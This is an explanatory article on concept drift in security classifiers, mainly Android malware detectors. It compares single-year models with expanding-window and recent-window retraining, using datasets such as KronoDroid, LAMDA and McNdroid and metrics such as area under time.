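# Retraining on all past data versus deploying a single-year model: two responses to concept drift in security classifiers

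## Concept drift and the training schedules being compared

A security classifier is a model that labels inputs, such as apps, files, network traffic or prompts, as malicious or benign. Engineers train it on labelled examples, then run it on new, unlabelled inputs. This works as long as the new inputs resemble the old ones. In security, the resemblance fades fairly quickly because operating systems change, ordinary developers adopt new tools, and attackers rewrite their code, partly to evade the classifier. Concept drift is this change over time in the joint distribution of inputs and labels.

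The response to concept drift that requires the least work is to train a model on one year of data, deploy it and leave it unchanged. Retraining at intervals on all the data collected so far takes more work. How much it helps has to be measured for both ordinary accuracy and resistance to evasion, in which someone deliberately alters a sample to pass as benign, because a detector needs both. Many of the measurements come from Android malware, so the examples here do too.

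### Building a detector from labelled apps

An Android app arrives as a compressed archive that contains its code and a manifest file. The manifest lists the permissions the app requests, such as permission to open network connections or read the phone's identity. It also contains intent filters, which declare the kinds of message from the system or other apps that the app will respond to. Software can extract all this without running the app, so researchers call these static features. Each permission becomes one column in a table, with a 1 if the app requests it and a 0 if not.

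Some columns separate the two classes much better than others. Guerra Manzanares (2022), in *Machine Learning-Based Detection and Characterization of Evolving Threats*, found that 91.6% of malware samples requested permission to read the phone's state, compared with 27.4% of benign apps. Internet access was less useful for telling them apart, since 97.7% of malware samples and 81.7% of benign apps requested it. A learning algorithm such as a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, searches for combinations of columns that separate the classes better than any single column does.

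Dynamic features require running the app. A system call is a request from a program to the core of the operating system, for example to read a file or fetch the time. Guerra Manzanares installed each app on a phone and on an emulator (software that imitates a phone), let it run untouched for 60 seconds, and logged its system calls. The features are the counts for each of 288 possible calls. These counts depend heavily on whether the app runs on the phone or the emulator. On the phone, the median malware sample issued 3,258 calls and the median benign app 1,148. On the emulator the order reversed, with 2,363 for malware and 2,959 for benign apps.

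Guerra Manzanares first labeled each app by its source, such as a malware repository or a trusted app store, then checked the label with VirusTotal, which scans a file with more than 50 antivirus engines. Of 36,755 supposedly benign apps that ran on the phone, 4,856 failed the stricter check. He suspected that most of these were false alarms, since three or fewer engines had flagged 3,619 of them. But antivirus verdicts also change as vendors discover new malware, so any retraining schedule that adds recent apps adds the ones whose verdicts vendors have had the least time to revise.

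### What changes when data drifts

Write $x$ for an app's features and $y$ for its label. The training data come from a joint distribution that factors in two ways:

$$P(x,y)=P(y\mid x)\,P(x)=P(x\mid y)\,P(y)$$

Drift is any change in this distribution between two dates, and the consequences depend on which factor moves.

In virtual drift, $P(x)$ changes while $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same. *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Drift in ML-Based Android Malware Detection* (Sabbah, Jarrar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of attackers who change an app's code or behaviour while the malware still belongs to the same family (a group of samples with common source code). The correct label for any given set of features stays the same, but the model can still fail because more of the apps now fall in regions where it had few training examples.

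In real drift, $P(y\mid x)$ changes while, under the strict definition, $P(x)$ stays fixed. Sabbah and colleagues give the example of a new malware family arriving. Suppose the apps with a certain combination of text-message and network permissions were once almost all messaging apps, and a new fraud family with exactly the same combination then replaces them. The features are the same, but the correct label has changed from benign to malicious. A real new family would seldom leave $P(x)$ unchanged, so most cases are hybrid drift, in which both $P(x)$ and $P(y\mid x)$ change. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026), the central study of retraining and evasion on Android, treats its data as hybrid.

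The class proportions, $P(y)$, can also change. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) collects estimates of the malicious share of Android apps, which range from about 6% in industry telemetry to 16.3% in a large research archive. A shift in this share changes how likely an app with a given feature is to be malicious, even if the features within each class stay the same. For example, the phone-state permission appears in 91.6% of malware and 27.4% of benign apps. By Bayes' rule, an app with this permission has a 27% chance of being malicious if malware makes up 10% of apps, and a 97% chance if it makes up 90%.

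Drift can be abrupt, incremental (a slow, continuous shift), gradual (old and new patterns alternate for a while) or recurring. Recurring drift is one argument for keeping old data, since a pattern that has disappeared may return.

### Five schedules on one timeline

Suppose it is the end of 2014 and a team has labelled apps from 2008 onwards. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* compares five training schedules, which would apply to this team's data as follows.

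1. Same-year baseline: split the 2014 apps at random into a training part and a held-out part, with the same class proportions in each. Train on the first and test on the second. The model never changes and never meets another year.
2. Cross-year deployment: train on the 2014 apps and freeze the model. Test it on 2015, then on 2016, and so on to 2020.
3. Expanding-window retraining: train on everything from 2008 through 2014 and test on later apps. A year later, add the 2015 apps, train a new model from scratch on 2008 through 2015, and test on what follows. Repeat every year.
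4. Recent-window retraining: follow the same calendar, but train only on the latest three years. The window is 2012 through 2014 at first, then 2013 through 2015.
5. Size-matched expanding window: start from the same pool as the expanding window, but draw from it only as many apps as the single-year model had. Draw again and retrain each year, and test on later apps.

In cross-year deployment, a model stays unchanged after its initial training, so the common phrase "cross-year retraining" is wrong. The confusion probably arises because researchers train a separate model for each starting year and plot the results together, which can look like a single model receiving updates.

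The same-year baseline is a control, not a schedule anyone would deploy. It provides a reference score by estimating how well the classifier performs when the training and test data come from the same period. The size-matched window is also a control. An expanding window covers more years and contains more apps than a single year, and either could explain a better score. Cutting the sample down removes the difference in the number of apps. In the 2026 study, the match is exact for apps run on real phones, with 3,747 training samples under both schedules, but loose for the emulator, with 3,668 under one schedule and 2,220 under the other.

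These schedules differ mostly in what goes into the training set, and when to retrain is a separate choice. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compares a static model, one retrained at fixed intervals, and one retrained only when a detector reports drift. The detectors check only for changes in the features, because a deployed malware classifier generally has no correct labels for measuring its accuracy. A team could combine such a detector with any of the training windows above.

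### Testing in time order

Sabbah and colleagues also test their single-year models on earlier years, for example training on 2015 and testing on 2011. This is a valid way to study how data differ between periods, but it is a poor guide to deployment, where every app the model classifies arrives after training has finished.

The usual mistake is to shuffle apps from all years together before splitting them into training and test sets. Malware comes in families of close variants, so a random split tends to put at least one member of every family in the training set, and the model then recognises the other members in the test set. A deployed model has to detect families that did not exist when it was trained. Kan and colleagues measured the difference on 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, using Drebin, a linear classifier over static features. They scored it by F1, the harmonic mean of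 precision (the share of apps flagged as malware that are malware) and recall (the share of malware that the model catches). Drebin scored 0.85 under ten-fold cross-validation, which tests on each random tenth of the data in turn after training on the rest, but 0.47 when trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next four years.

So their first rule is that every training sample must be older than every test sample. The second is that the benign and malicious apps within any test period must come from the same stretch of time, and the same should hold in training. Otherwise the model may learn to tell old apps from new ones, using clues such as programming interfaces that did not exist when the older class was written. The third is that the share of malware in the test data should match the share in the wild, which they put at roughly 10% for Android in those years. Too much malware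 in the test set raises precision, and F1 with it, without improving the model.

The same-year baseline slightly violates the first rule, because with a random split within 2014, a model can be trained on December apps and tested on January apps. This makes the baseline generous, so there may be no retraining schedule that could fully close the gap between it and a deployed model.

A time-ordered test produces a series of scores, one per month or year, and comparing two series by eye is awkward. Area under time (AUT), which Kan and colleagues' project introduced, reduces a series to one number. If $f_k$ is the score in test period $k$ and there are $N$ periods, then

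$$\mathrm{AUT}(f,N)=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{f_k+f_{k+1}}{2}$$

Area under time (AUT) is the area under the line joining a model's scores in successive periods, scaled so that a perfect classifier gets 1. If a model scores 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50 in four periods, the averages of neighbouring scores are 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55. Their sum is 2.10, which divided by 3 gives an AUT of 0.70. A second model that scores 0.90, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.50 has the same first and last scores, but its AUT is 0.58 because its performance drops sooner.

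An AUT value is hard to interpret without its test period. Over 48 months, Drebin had an AUT of 0.50 and a neural network using the same features had 0.49. Over the first 24 months, the neural network had the higher AUT, 0.64 compared with Drebin's 0.61.

### KronoDroid

*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* and the 2025 study by Sabbah and colleagues both use KronoDroid, a collection of Android apps dated from 2008 to 2020. Guerra Manzanares and two co-authors released it in 2021. Their paper, *KronoDroid*, criticised earlier datasets for giving "a static snapshot of a non-stationary phenomenon".

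Of the initial 93,894 apps, 78,137 remained in the real-device partition and 63,991 in the emulator partition after removing duplicates and apps that failed to install or run. Most of the apps missing from the emulator partition are malware. The emulator imitated a phone on a desktop-type processor, and 19,788 malware samples failed to install on it, often because they contained code only for phone chips.

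The 2026 study takes 166 static and 288 dynamic features from each partition and describes the static ones as permissions and intents. However, KronoDroid has exactly 166 columns for standard permissions and records intent filters separately as lists and totals, so the static results may be based only on permissions.

Sabbah and colleagues published the counts by year. The last column below follows from their real-device figures.

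| Year | Benign, real device | Malware, real device | Benign, emulator | Malware, emulator | Malware share, real device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 64 | 934 | 66 | 686 | 94% |
| 2009 | 622 | 20 | 607 | 19 | 3% |
| 2010 | 5,074 | 269 | 4,978 | 260 | 5% |
| 2011 | 22,873 | 3,137 | 22,146 | 2,277 | 12% |
| 2012 | 342 | 7,564 | 309 | 6,498 | 96% |
| 2013 | 489 | 7,487 | 444 | 5,641 | 94% |
| 2014 | 632 | 8,005 | 596 | 6,286 | 93% |
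| 2015 | 720 | 1,424 | 689 | 1,031 | 66% |
| 2016 | 743 | 2,445 | 715 | 1,941 | 77% |
| 2017 | 650 | 4,806 | 788 | 625 | 88% |
| 2018 | 775 | 4,006 | 733 | 2,299 | 84% |
| 2019 | 200 | 1,491 | 180 | 1,388 | 88% |
| 2020 | 275 | 1,048 | 1,002 | 256 | 79% |
| Published total | 36,755 | 41,382 | 35,246 | 28,745 | 53% |

None of the four series adds up to its published total; the real-device benign counts, for example, sum to 33,459. The two real-device entries for 2020 also appear to be swapped, since the emulator has 1,002 benign apps and 256 malware samples for that year. Neither problem is large enough to change the main pattern, which is that 62% of the benign apps on the real device date from 2011.

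That peak almost certainly reflects how the dataset was assembled and reveals little about Android in 2011. Old benign apps are hard to find because app stores replace them with newer versions. Of KronoDroid's original 39,060 benign apps, 29,941 came from MARVIN, an earlier research collection covering 2008 to 2014. The other two sources contributed 9,119 in total, so most of the 22,873 apps dated 2011 must have come from MARVIN.

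The year assigned to an app also depends on which date is used. Nobody knows when most apps were first written, so researchers use substitutes. KronoDroid provides four: the earliest and latest modification dates of the files inside the app, the date VirusTotal first received it, and the date anyone first saw it online. The 2026 study uses the latest modification date, which exists for nearly every app, but an attacker can forge it, and some samples have dates as late as 2107. An attacker can't forge VirusTotal's date, but it tends to be late because somebody has to submit the file first. By this date, benign apps peak in 2012. The date of the first online sighting is missing for almost all benign apps.

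The malware series has 934 samples in 2008 but 20 in 2009, probably because of forged dates. Android's app market opened only in late October 2008. Guerra Manzanares noticed that modification dates placed a good deal of ransomware in 2008, although Android ransomware first appeared in 2014, and concluded that someone had tampered with the dates. The training data for a 2008 model may therefore include a fair amount of much later malware.

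The uneven years affect the training sets available to each schedule. At the end of 2014, on the real-device counts, a single-year training set could draw on 8,637 apps, of which 7% are benign. The three-year window has 24,519 apps, of which 6% are benign. The full history has 57,512 apps, of which 52% are benign, and three quarters of those benign apps come from 2011. Switching from a recent window to the full history therefore changes both the class balance and the age of the data, and either could cause a difference in scores.

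The full history also conflicts with Kan and colleagues' second rule. About 95% of its benign apps date from before 2012, against 16% of its malware, so a model could do well in training by labelling apps that look old as benign. In their 2025 experiments, Sabbah and colleagues tried to balance the classes within each year by discarding surplus apps and generating synthetic ones where a class had too few. The 2026 study splits its same-year data by class and reports macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the two classes with equal weight. Accuracy would be a poor substitute on this dataset because a program that labelled every app as malware would be 96% accurate on apps from 2012 and 12% accurate on apps from 2011.

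## How a model trained on one period loses accuracy

A frozen model keeps the same rule for separating malware from benign apps while the apps change. On the large benchmarks, it mostly loses accuracy by missing more malware, while its false alarms change much less.

### Features that stop working

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TIF*, compared versions of Airpush, a malware family that pushes unwanted adverts. The 2014 version used a timer to trigger a notification every 24 hours. Android 8.0 later restricted background activity, so a newer version waits for a broadcast message to start the same service, and keeps the phone awake while it runs. Both versions download adverts over an ordinary web connection. A model that relied on the timer code might miss the newer version. Relying on internet access instead would avoid this problem, but the model would be a poor detector because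 most benign apps request internet access too.

So a feature has to be both stable and discriminative to be useful over time. Zheng and colleagues define these terms with the active ratio, which is the share of apps in a set $S$ that have feature $f$:

$$r(f,S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S} f(s)$$

Let $S_0$ be the training apps and $S_t$ the apps from a later period, with $S_t^+$ its malware and $S_t^-$ its benign apps. The feature $f$ is stable if $|r(f,S_t)-r(f,S_0)|\le\epsilon$ and discriminative if $|r(f,S_t^+)-r(f,S_t^-)|\ge\delta$, for chosen thresholds $\epsilon$ and $\delta$. In Guerra Manzanares's data, for example, the rates of the phone-state permission in malware and benign apps differ by 64 percentage points.

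Zheng and colleagues trained a neural network on static features of 2014 apps and tested it on 30 successive batches of apps up to 2021. The ten features that best separated the classes in 2014 stayed fairly stable, but F1 still fell because the network often relied on other features, whose power to separate the classes fluctuated. Standard training makes this more likely because it minimises the average error over all training apps pooled, so a short-lived pattern gets as much weight as a lasting one if both reduce the error equally.

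TIF, an alternative training method, splits the training data into shorter periods and adds a penalty whenever rescaling the network's output would lower its error in one of them. With the same features and the same 2014 apps, it raised AUT for 2015 from 0.859 to 0.928, so some of the performance lost in the first year was avoidable without new data. But TIF also changes how the network groups malware variants, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement.

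### Missed malware and false alarms in LAMDA

*LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,008,381 apps from AndroZoo, a research archive that collects apps from Google Play and other stores. The apps date from 2013 to 2025, except for 2015, which had no valid entries. An app counts as benign if no VirusTotal engine flags it and as malware if at least four do. The benchmark leaves out apps with one to three flags.

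The team trained four kinds of model on 4,561 static features of apps from 2013 and 2014, and held back the last month of each year as a reference test. LightGBM performed best on that test. It builds decision trees in sequence, and each tree corrects the errors of the trees before it.

| Test apps | F1 | Malware missed | Benign apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last months of 2013 and 2014 | 97.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
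| 2016–2017 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The other three models also declined, and averaged between 42% and 48% F1 in 2018–2025.

False alarms may have stayed rare because the model flags an app only when it finds positive evidence, such as programming interfaces and web addresses it learned from old malware. An unfamiliar app tends to lack that evidence whether it is benign or malicious, so the model labels it benign. Haque and colleagues suggest instead that benign apps behave more consistently over time. This is less likely, because *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) found that benign apps drifted more than malware in data from the same archive.

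False alarms rose when Haque and colleagues cut the feature set to about 920. A linear classifier then wrongly flagged 17.1% of benign apps from 2016–2017, up from 4.7%, and missed 46.2% of malware, down from 55.6%. With fewer features to separate the two classes, more apps of both kinds probably looked like old malware.

### Three kinds of feature in McNdroid

McNdroid contains 858,859 apps from the same years, labelled by the same rule. To compare three feature types on identical apps, Kamol and colleagues kept only apps for which they could extract static features, dynamic features and features of the function-call graph, which records which functions in an app call which others. They trained only on apps from 2013 and limited the static features to those found in that year, so the model cannot use a permission or web domain that first appeared later.

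The table gives F1 for LightGBM and for a linear support vector machine (SVM), the kind of classifier Drebin uses.

| Features | LightGBM, 2014 | LightGBM, 2016–2017 | LightGBM, 2018–2025 | SVM, 2014 | SVM, 2016–2017 | SVM, 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 91.6% | 40.3% | 35.7% | 90.0% | 43.9% | 33.3% |
| Dynamic | 85.2% | 34.7% | 25.3% | 76.9% | 40.2% | 29.1% |
| Graph | 91.5% | 32.6% | 29.8% | 86.2% | 31.1% | 13.7% |
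| Static and graph | 91.9% | 39.5% | 48.0% | 89.5% | 39.3% | 34.1% |

Combining static and graph features helped LightGBM a good deal in the last period but hardly helped the SVM. *McNdroid* uses the best-scoring combination for each model and test period in its main comparison, but nobody could have known in 2013 which combination that would be. A different combination, with one LightGBM model per feature type and another model to merge their outputs, scored 31.9% in 2018–2025, which is worse than static features alone.

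Kamol and colleagues also measured how far the features themselves had moved since 2013. For each feature they took the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest vertical distance between two cumulative distributions:

$$D_t=\sup_x\,|F_t(x)-F_{2013}(x)|$$

For a yes-or-no feature, this is the change in the share of apps that have it. The average over graph features rose from 0.0006 when comparing 2013 with itself to 0.1405 when comparing 2013 with 2025. Static and dynamic features changed less. Android updates are a plausible cause because they add, change and retire programming interfaces, which changes the functions apps call.

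A larger shift doesn't necessarily mean a larger loss of accuracy. In 2018–2025, LightGBM scored higher with graph features, which had shifted the most, than with dynamic ones. The shift statistic describes only $P(x)$, while the loss of accuracy also depends on which features the model uses and whether they still indicate the same label.

The contributions of different features to the predictions also changed. Calls to Android's telephony interface accounted for 14.3% of the graph features' total contribution in the 2014 test and 4.8% in 2018–2025, while the share from general graph statistics rose from 5.4% to 15.5%. Three classifiers trained on 2013 apps, one for each feature type, agreed well on 2014 apps, with a kappa of 0.768 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). By 2024, they agreed less often than would be expected by chance.

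### Longer gaps and harder years

Yearly scores in LAMDA are much more uneven than the steady decline suggested by the multi-year averages. LightGBM's F1 for 2016–2017 has a mean of 59.5% and a standard deviation of 28 points. Because the average covers only two years and scores varied little between runs, the model must have scored close to 90% in one year and 30% in the other. Haque and colleagues report a sharp drop between 2016 and 2017. Scores recovered in 2019–2022 and fell again between 2023 and 2024. The frozen model therefore did better on some apps from eight years after training than on apps from three years after.

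Changes in a few large malware families probably explain much of this. Of McNdroid's ten largest families, nine were already common in 2013, when they made up 73% of its malware. Their share was still 53% in 2016 but only 10% in 2017. Between those two years, Dowgin fell from 2,259 samples to 32, while the tenth family, Dnotua, rose from 35 to 3,547. The nine older families' share recovered to 24% in 2019, which fits the better scores. The fit is imperfect, because their share was down to 5% in 2021 and LAMDA's scores had not collapsed again.

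Counting new families would not have revealed this pattern. LAMDA has 88 new families in 2017 and 259 in 2019, yet the model did better in 2019. The share of malware that the labelling tool could not group with any other sample would not have revealed it either, since that share rose from 42% in 2017 to 84% in 2021.

The low F1 scores at the end of the series have an at least partly different cause, the scarcity of malware in the test data. Suppose a model catches 35.9% of malware and flags 1.3% of benign apps every year, which are LightGBM's averages for 2018–2025. On LAMDA's 2019 apps, 46% of which are malware, its F1 would be 52%. In 2025, when only 23 of the 44,663 apps are malware, it would catch about eight of them and raise about 580 false alarms. Its F1 would be 3%, even though it recognised both classes as well as before. The share of malware missed does not depend on how common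 malware is, but with 23 samples it is a very rough estimate.

Class balance can't explain the drop in F1 between 2016 and 2017. Malware fell from 41% to 22% of the apps, but that change would lower F1 by only about two points at the model's average error rates for those two years.

How a team assembles its dataset also affects how hard each year is to classify. Haque and colleagues repeated their test on APIGraph, an older Android collection, training on 2012. LightGBM's F1 was 86.0% in 2013 and 66.8% in 2014, then averaged 68.2% over 2015–2018, so it did not decline further after the first large drop. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond the TESSERACT* that this collection is easier partly because it counts an app as malware only if at least 15 antivirus engines flag it, which leaves out the more ambiguous samples. When they rebuilt the collection with a threshold of two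 engines, AUT over the last 18 months fell from 0.84 to 0.68 for HCC, a neural network that uses family labels in training.

Its malware also comes mainly from one source, a malware-sharing site, and its benign apps from another, Google Play, so a model can do well by learning where apps come from. Chow and colleagues tested the effect of the source with no time gap. Drebin, trained on Google Play apps, scored 0.78 on other Google Play apps and 0.27 on apps from other stores. A change in the mix of stores from one year to the next could look like several years of drift, and neither LAMDA nor McNdroid describes a control for this effect.

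The date used to order samples can make a test year look harder than it was for users. Old malware keeps circulating for years, as Chow and colleagues confirmed with industry partners. A test ordered by modification date, like those in the 2026 Android study, places a republished sample in the year its code dates from. The malware in a later test year is therefore newer, on average, than the malware users encountered that year, so an old model probably looks worse than it would in use.

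### Temporal luck

Keeping the gap between training and testing fixed is one way to separate its effect from that of particular years. Chow and colleagues trained detectors on one year and tested them on the next, then moved both years forward by one and repeated the process. They used the Transcendent dataset, which matches Kan and colleagues' data in size and years, and measured performance as AUT over 12 months, based on F1.

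| Training year and test year | Drebin | DeepDrebin | MalScan | RAMDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, 2015 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| 2015, 2016 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 2016, 2017 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| 2017, 2018 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.74 |

DeepDrebin is a neural network that uses Drebin's features. MalScan is a random forest that uses function-call graphs, and RAMDA is a neural network that uses permissions, intents and sensitive programming interfaces.

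The gap between training and test data is one year in every row, but Drebin's score still ranges from 0.63 to 0.80. Among the first three detectors, Drebin is best and MalScan worst when the training year is 2014, but the order reverses when it is 2017. Chow and colleagues call this temporal luck. A split that respects time order can still overstate a detector's performance if the training year was unusually informative or the test year happened to drift little. They expect the same in other malware domains, though they tested only Android. Of the 42 Android malware datasets they surveyed, only seven came with an evaluation on different temporal splits.

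Their remedy is the average area under time (A-AUT). Divide the data into training windows, follow each with a test window, and compute the AUT for each pair. Apps from 2014 through 2019 with 12-month windows give five pairs, and 24-month test windows would give four. If $a_i$ is the AUT of pair $i$ and there are $k$ pairs, A-AUT is the mean together with the standard deviation:

$$\mu=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}a_i,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(a_i-\mu)^2}$$

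Drebin's four scores have a mean of 0.72 and a standard deviation of 0.06, while DeepDrebin's have a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Drebin is thus slightly better on average and its scores vary less, but a lead of 0.02 over four pairs is weak evidence that it would score higher on a fifth.

A-AUT with one-year windows doesn't measure how a model performs after its first year, though cross-year deployment can last several years. It also changes the training year and the test year together, so a low score could be due to either year.

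Separating the effects of training year, test year and the gap between them takes a grid in which models from every training year are tested on every test year, as in much of Sabbah and colleagues' 2025 work. Comparing models on the same test year then holds that year's difficulty constant. Even a full grid can't fully separate the three effects, because the gap is the test year minus the training year, so a steady trend in one can look like steady trends in the other two. The same problem affects the correlation that *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* reports between the gap and the loss of resistance to evasion.

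The measured benefit of retraining depends heavily on which single-year model is used for comparison. Suppose a retrained detector scores 0.80 on 2018 apps, and frozen models from 2014, 2016 and 2017 score 0.45, 0.60 and 0.78. The gain from retraining is then 35, 20 or 2 points. In KronoDroid, almost any retraining schedule would beat a model trained on the real-device apps from 2009, which include only 20 malware samples. A fair test would measure the gain over every available single-year model on the same test apps, including the most recent model, which is usually the hardest to beat.

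## What periodic retraining on all history does for ordinary accuracy

In the best Android measurement, periodic retraining on all past data recovers most of the accuracy that a frozen model loses, but only if the team can label new apps quickly and the features still separate the classes.

### One round of retraining

Suppose a team that retrains every month has, at the start of February 2016, labelled apps going back to January 2014. It first collects the apps that arrived in January 2016.

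The team then needs labels, which are usually the slowest and most expensive part of retraining. Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label only 80 objects a day by hand. VirusTotal's antivirus verdicts are cheaper, but they take about a year to settle. The team can train now on verdicts that may change, or wait and train on older apps with better labels. If it waits the year, the newest apps in its February 2016 training set will date from January 2015, so the new model will be a year out of date at release.

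Next the team rebuilds the features. Before the classifier can use a new permission or programming interface, the table needs a column for it, and every old app needs a value in that column. This can be slow. Drebin's full feature set has over two million columns, and Kan and colleagues estimated that extracting it from the whole AndroZoo archive would take their three servers close to three years.

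The team pools the apps from January 2016 with all the earlier ones and trains a new model from scratch. If every month brings the same number of apps, January 2016 makes up 4% of the pool. By the end of 2018, the newest month would make up less than 2%.

Most classifiers output a score, so the team also has to choose a threshold above which an app counts as malware. The team usually holds back some labelled apps and picks the threshold that gives a tolerable false-alarm rate on them. *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (Bošanský, Hospodková and colleagues, 2024) did this for Windows programs, with targets that included 1% and 0.1%. Even though the models were new, the actual false-alarm rates on files from the following period were mostly a little above the target, and in a few periods well above it.

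Finally, the team deploys the model and leaves it unchanged until the next round. If the team retrains monthly and gets labels instantly, the newest training apps are at most about a month older than the apps the model classifies. Each month of labelling delay adds a month to that gap.

### Four years of monthly retraining

Kan and colleagues ran this schedule on their Android apps from 2014 to 2018. They trained Drebin and DeepDrebin on the 2014 apps, then tested on each following month and added that month's apps to the training set. They compared this with three options that take less work: no updates, active learning and rejection.

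In active learning, experts label only a few of the new apps before each retraining. Uncertainty sampling, the version used here, picks the apps whose predictions are least certain, because their labels should help most in correcting the boundary between the classes. Rejection leaves the model unchanged and quarantines its least reliable decisions for someone to check.

The table gives AUT based on F1. The label counts cover all 48 months.

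| Method | New apps labelled | Drebin, 48 months | DeepDrebin, 48 months | Drebin, first 24 | DeepDrebin, first 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0 | 0.496 | 0.489 | 0.609 | 0.636 |
| Active learning, 1% | 1,993 | 0.632 | 0.651 | 0.723 | 0.660 |
| Active learning, 5% | 10,052 | 0.698 | 0.713 | 0.778 | 0.709 |
| Active learning, 10% | 20,127 | 0.705 | 0.753 | 0.808 | 0.757 |
| Active learning, 25% | 50,355 | 0.763 | 0.793 | 0.809 | 0.775 |
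| Retraining on everything | 201,490 | 0.794 | 0.819 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| Rejection | 0 | 0.537 | 0.613 | 0.658 | 0.779 |

Retraining on all past data raised AUT by about 0.30 for Drebin and 0.33 for DeepDrebin. Their cross-validation scores, 0.85 and 0.84, are rough estimates of their performance without drift. By those estimates, retraining recovered about 84% of the performance Drebin lost to drift and 94% of what DeepDrebin lost. These percentages are approximate because cross-validation pools all the years, while AUT averages monthly scores.

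Retraining on this schedule requires 201,490 labels, or about 138 a day for four years. A company could manage about 80 a day by hand, and the dataset is only a small sample of the apps in AndroZoo. Kan and colleagues therefore treat the schedule as a performance ceiling that few teams could reach in practice.

Labelling 1% of new apps, around 42 a month, gave both detectors nearly half of the improvement they got from labelling all of them. Over the first 24 months, Drebin did as well with 10% of the labels as with the full set. The full set helped more over a longer period, and it helped DeepDrebin more than Drebin.

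Someone has to check the apps that rejection quarantines, and the table leaves out that work. Drebin quarantined 29,391 apps and DeepDrebin 35,127. Labelling 20,127 apps and retraining on them would have given Drebin a score of 0.705, compared with 0.537 with rejection. If analysts are going to inspect uncertain apps anyway, it seems wasteful not to train on the results.

Kan and colleagues also changed the share of malware in the training set, which requires no additional labels. They chose the shares that worked best on the last four months of 2014, 55% for Drebin and 20% for DeepDrebin. Without updates, this raised the 48-month AUT to 0.505 for Drebin and 0.534 for DeepDrebin. Combined with full retraining, it gave 0.802 and 0.838, so adjusting the share improved slightly on retraining alone but was far from a substitute for it.

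Labels that had years to settle inflate the retraining scores, because a real team retraining in February 2015 would have had only early verdicts on January's apps. However, the detectors used the 10,000 most important features from a model trained on 2014 apps. The retrained models could learn new weights for these features, but they could not use an interface or web address that first appeared in 2016. Rebuilding the features each month might have raised the scores.

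The experiment also has no schedule that discards old apps. Active learning and full retraining both keep the 2014 data and add to it, so the results show the value of adding new apps but not of keeping old ones. Malware was about 10% of the apps in every month, so the class mix stayed steady as the pool grew. In KronoDroid, by contrast, most of the benign apps come from a single year.

Retraining may help less with file types other than Android apps. A model trained on Windows programs from the first three months of 2017 had an AUT of 0.80 over the next 21 months without updates. A PDF malware detector had an AUT of 0.97 over ten weeks, although that is a short time for drift to appear. Kan and colleagues left both file types out of the retraining comparison because they drifted less than Android apps.

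A newer case is *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a benchmark for detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a language model to break its safety rules. It contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023. Most earlier jailbreak collections had no dates, so nobody could use them to test a detector on attacks newer than its training data. As with malware, the drift comes from attackers adapting to defenses. They look for new templates that still work as providers make their models safer. As in APIGraph, the two classes come mainly from different sources (jailbreak collections and chat logs), which could inflate a detector's score.

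### Nine models on KronoDroid and Troid

The 2025 study by Sabbah and colleagues covers more kinds of model and feature. They tested random forests, gradient boosting, nearest neighbours, four types of neural network and two large language models. They trained on single years and also used what they call the incremental strategy, an expanding window that starts with 2008 and 2009.

On KronoDroid, a random forest retrained on data from 2008 through 2014 reached an accuracy of 0.95 with static features (permissions) but only 0.76 with dynamic features (system calls). A random split of the real-device apps that ignored time gave 0.98 and 0.94, so retraining worked much better with permissions than with system calls. The single-year models varied a good deal, especially those from 2008 to 2013, which had the most uneven training data.

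The choice of algorithm mattered less. The seven conventional models followed similar patterns over time, though all used default settings, and tuning might have made them differ more. The two language models, LLaMA and Exaone, classified each new app using a prompt that contained 30 labelled apps from one year, so updating the detector only means changing the examples. Exaone's median F1 on emulator data was close to 1.00, but each test year had only ten apps, and performance still fell in some years when Sabbah and colleagues repeated the test with 50 examples and 20 test apps.

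The most useful numbers on retraining come from Troid, a set of 4,459 benign apps and 569 malware samples from Google Play, dated 2019 to 2023. Sabbah and colleagues represented each app in two ways, as text and as an image. The text is the app's sequence of API calls, with more weight given to calls that are common in that app but rare in others. The image is made from the app's raw bytes, in grayscale or colour. They then trained gradient boosting models on data from a growing set of years.

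The table shows accuracy followed by F1 on apps from 2023.

| Training years | Text, original | Text, balanced | Grayscale, original | Grayscale, balanced | Colour, original | Colour, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | 0.96 / 0.49 | 0.49 / 0.44 | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.57 / 0.47 | 0.92 / 0.69 | 0.67 / 0.62 |
| 2019–2021 | 0.96 / 0.54 | 0.51 / 0.48 | 0.93 / 0.75 | 0.73 / 0.71 | 0.94 / 0.75 | 0.77 / 0.76 |
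| 2019–2022 | 0.96 / 0.49 | 0.55 / 0.51 | 0.94 / 0.77 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.94 / 0.76 | 0.81 / 0.80 |

The first column has an accuracy of 0.96 but an F1 of only 0.49 because the 2023 text data has 907 benign apps and only 32 malware samples. A program that labeled every app benign would be right 97% of the time, but its F1 would be 0.98 for the benign class and 0 for malware, which average to 0.49. The text model was probably doing little better.

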